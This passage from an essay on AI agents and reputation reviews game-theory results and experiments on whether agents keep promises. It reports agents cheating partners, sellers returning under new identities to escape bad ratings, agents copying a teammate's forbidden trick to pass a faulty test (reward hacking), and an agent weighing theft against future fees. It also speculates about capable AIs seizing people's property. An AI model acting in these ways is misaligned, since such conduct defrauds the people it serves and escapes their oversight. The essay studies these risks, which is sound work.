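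The ruler with ten counterparts would cheat the tenth if the other nine stopped dealing with him for one period, but not if they stopped for two. An agent in his position would therefore keep its promise only if all newcomers, including honest ones, had to wait at least two periods to do business. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation in a large population whose members meet at random and occasionally make mistakes.

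Current agents do not seem to follow this convention. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents were less cooperative towards partners that had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no record at all. When a partner had just cheated someone else, agents cheated it 80–100% of the time. If a cheat could take a new name among such agents, it would escape this punishment and be treated better than an honest agent. Lei and colleagues report that 63% of their sellers planned to return under a new identity after ruining their ratings.

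A long record may not keep an agent honest if customers trust it with a lot of money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose customers entrust it with 1,000 each period and pay a fee of 2%. At a discount factor of 0.9, its fees are worth 200 in total, counting the current period. If it can run off with half the money, it gains 500, so it would steal even if it could never work again. A deposit of 350, forfeited if it steals, would keep it honest by reducing the gain to 150, which is less than the fees are worth.

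### Records that strangers can read

Agents can leave much fuller records than medieval kings did. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The standard has three registries. The first gives each agent an identifier, the second lets clients leave feedback that anyone can read, and the third holds evidence from other parties, such as proof of which software an agent is running.

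If onlookers had only a 50% chance of hearing about a breach, a public record that reached them all would double the expected loss from it. But they would still have to consider the breach relevant and act on it, and the two studies of games with strangers suggest that agents do not always do this even when they have the facts.

An identifier also doesn't stop an agent from starting again under a new one. Gatta and colleagues note that new identifiers are often cheap to create and that ERC-8004 does not tie them to a person or company that others could hold responsible. A record of the underlying model would be harder to escape, since a renamed copy still runs the same model. Someone also has to report the breach. If only clients can leave feedback, a shareholder or pensioner whom an AI has robbed may have no way to warn anyone.

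### Onlookers who copy a breach

Onlookers who learn of misconduct may join in instead of punishing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. After seeing that a teammate had used the trick and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats, 34% of agents that saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

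The study shows that onlookers do not always withdraw when they learn of a breach. It does not show how they would react to a robbery, because nobody in these tasks had broken a promise to another party and the teammates lost nothing by the cheating. In the example of strong and weaker AIs, if a seizure of people's property went unpunished, some of the weaker AIs might take a share instead of going on strike.

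### What games can tell us about more capable AIs

In most of these experiments, the agents had instructions to maximise their own score or profit, so the results show how well a model pursues an assigned goal but provide little evidence of whether it would keep a promise for its own sake. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in one test recognised that it was a simulation, so they may have treated the suppliers' losses as unreal.

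The rules also protected the players from things a far more capable AI might do. A donor could refuse to give but could not take what the recipient already had, and no agent could delete the record or force the others to keep dealing with it. The agents in each game were also fairly evenly matched and all had something to offer, whereas the worry about future AIs is that people will be much weaker and have no useful work to bargain with.

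Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models gave nothing when nobody else could find out, gave often when others could, and generally gave more when the future mattered more to them. This result may carry over to more capable AIs better than the other results. If those AIs follow their incentives at least as closely, the promises today's models break matter less than whether future AIs will have anything to lose by breaking a promise to people they do not need.
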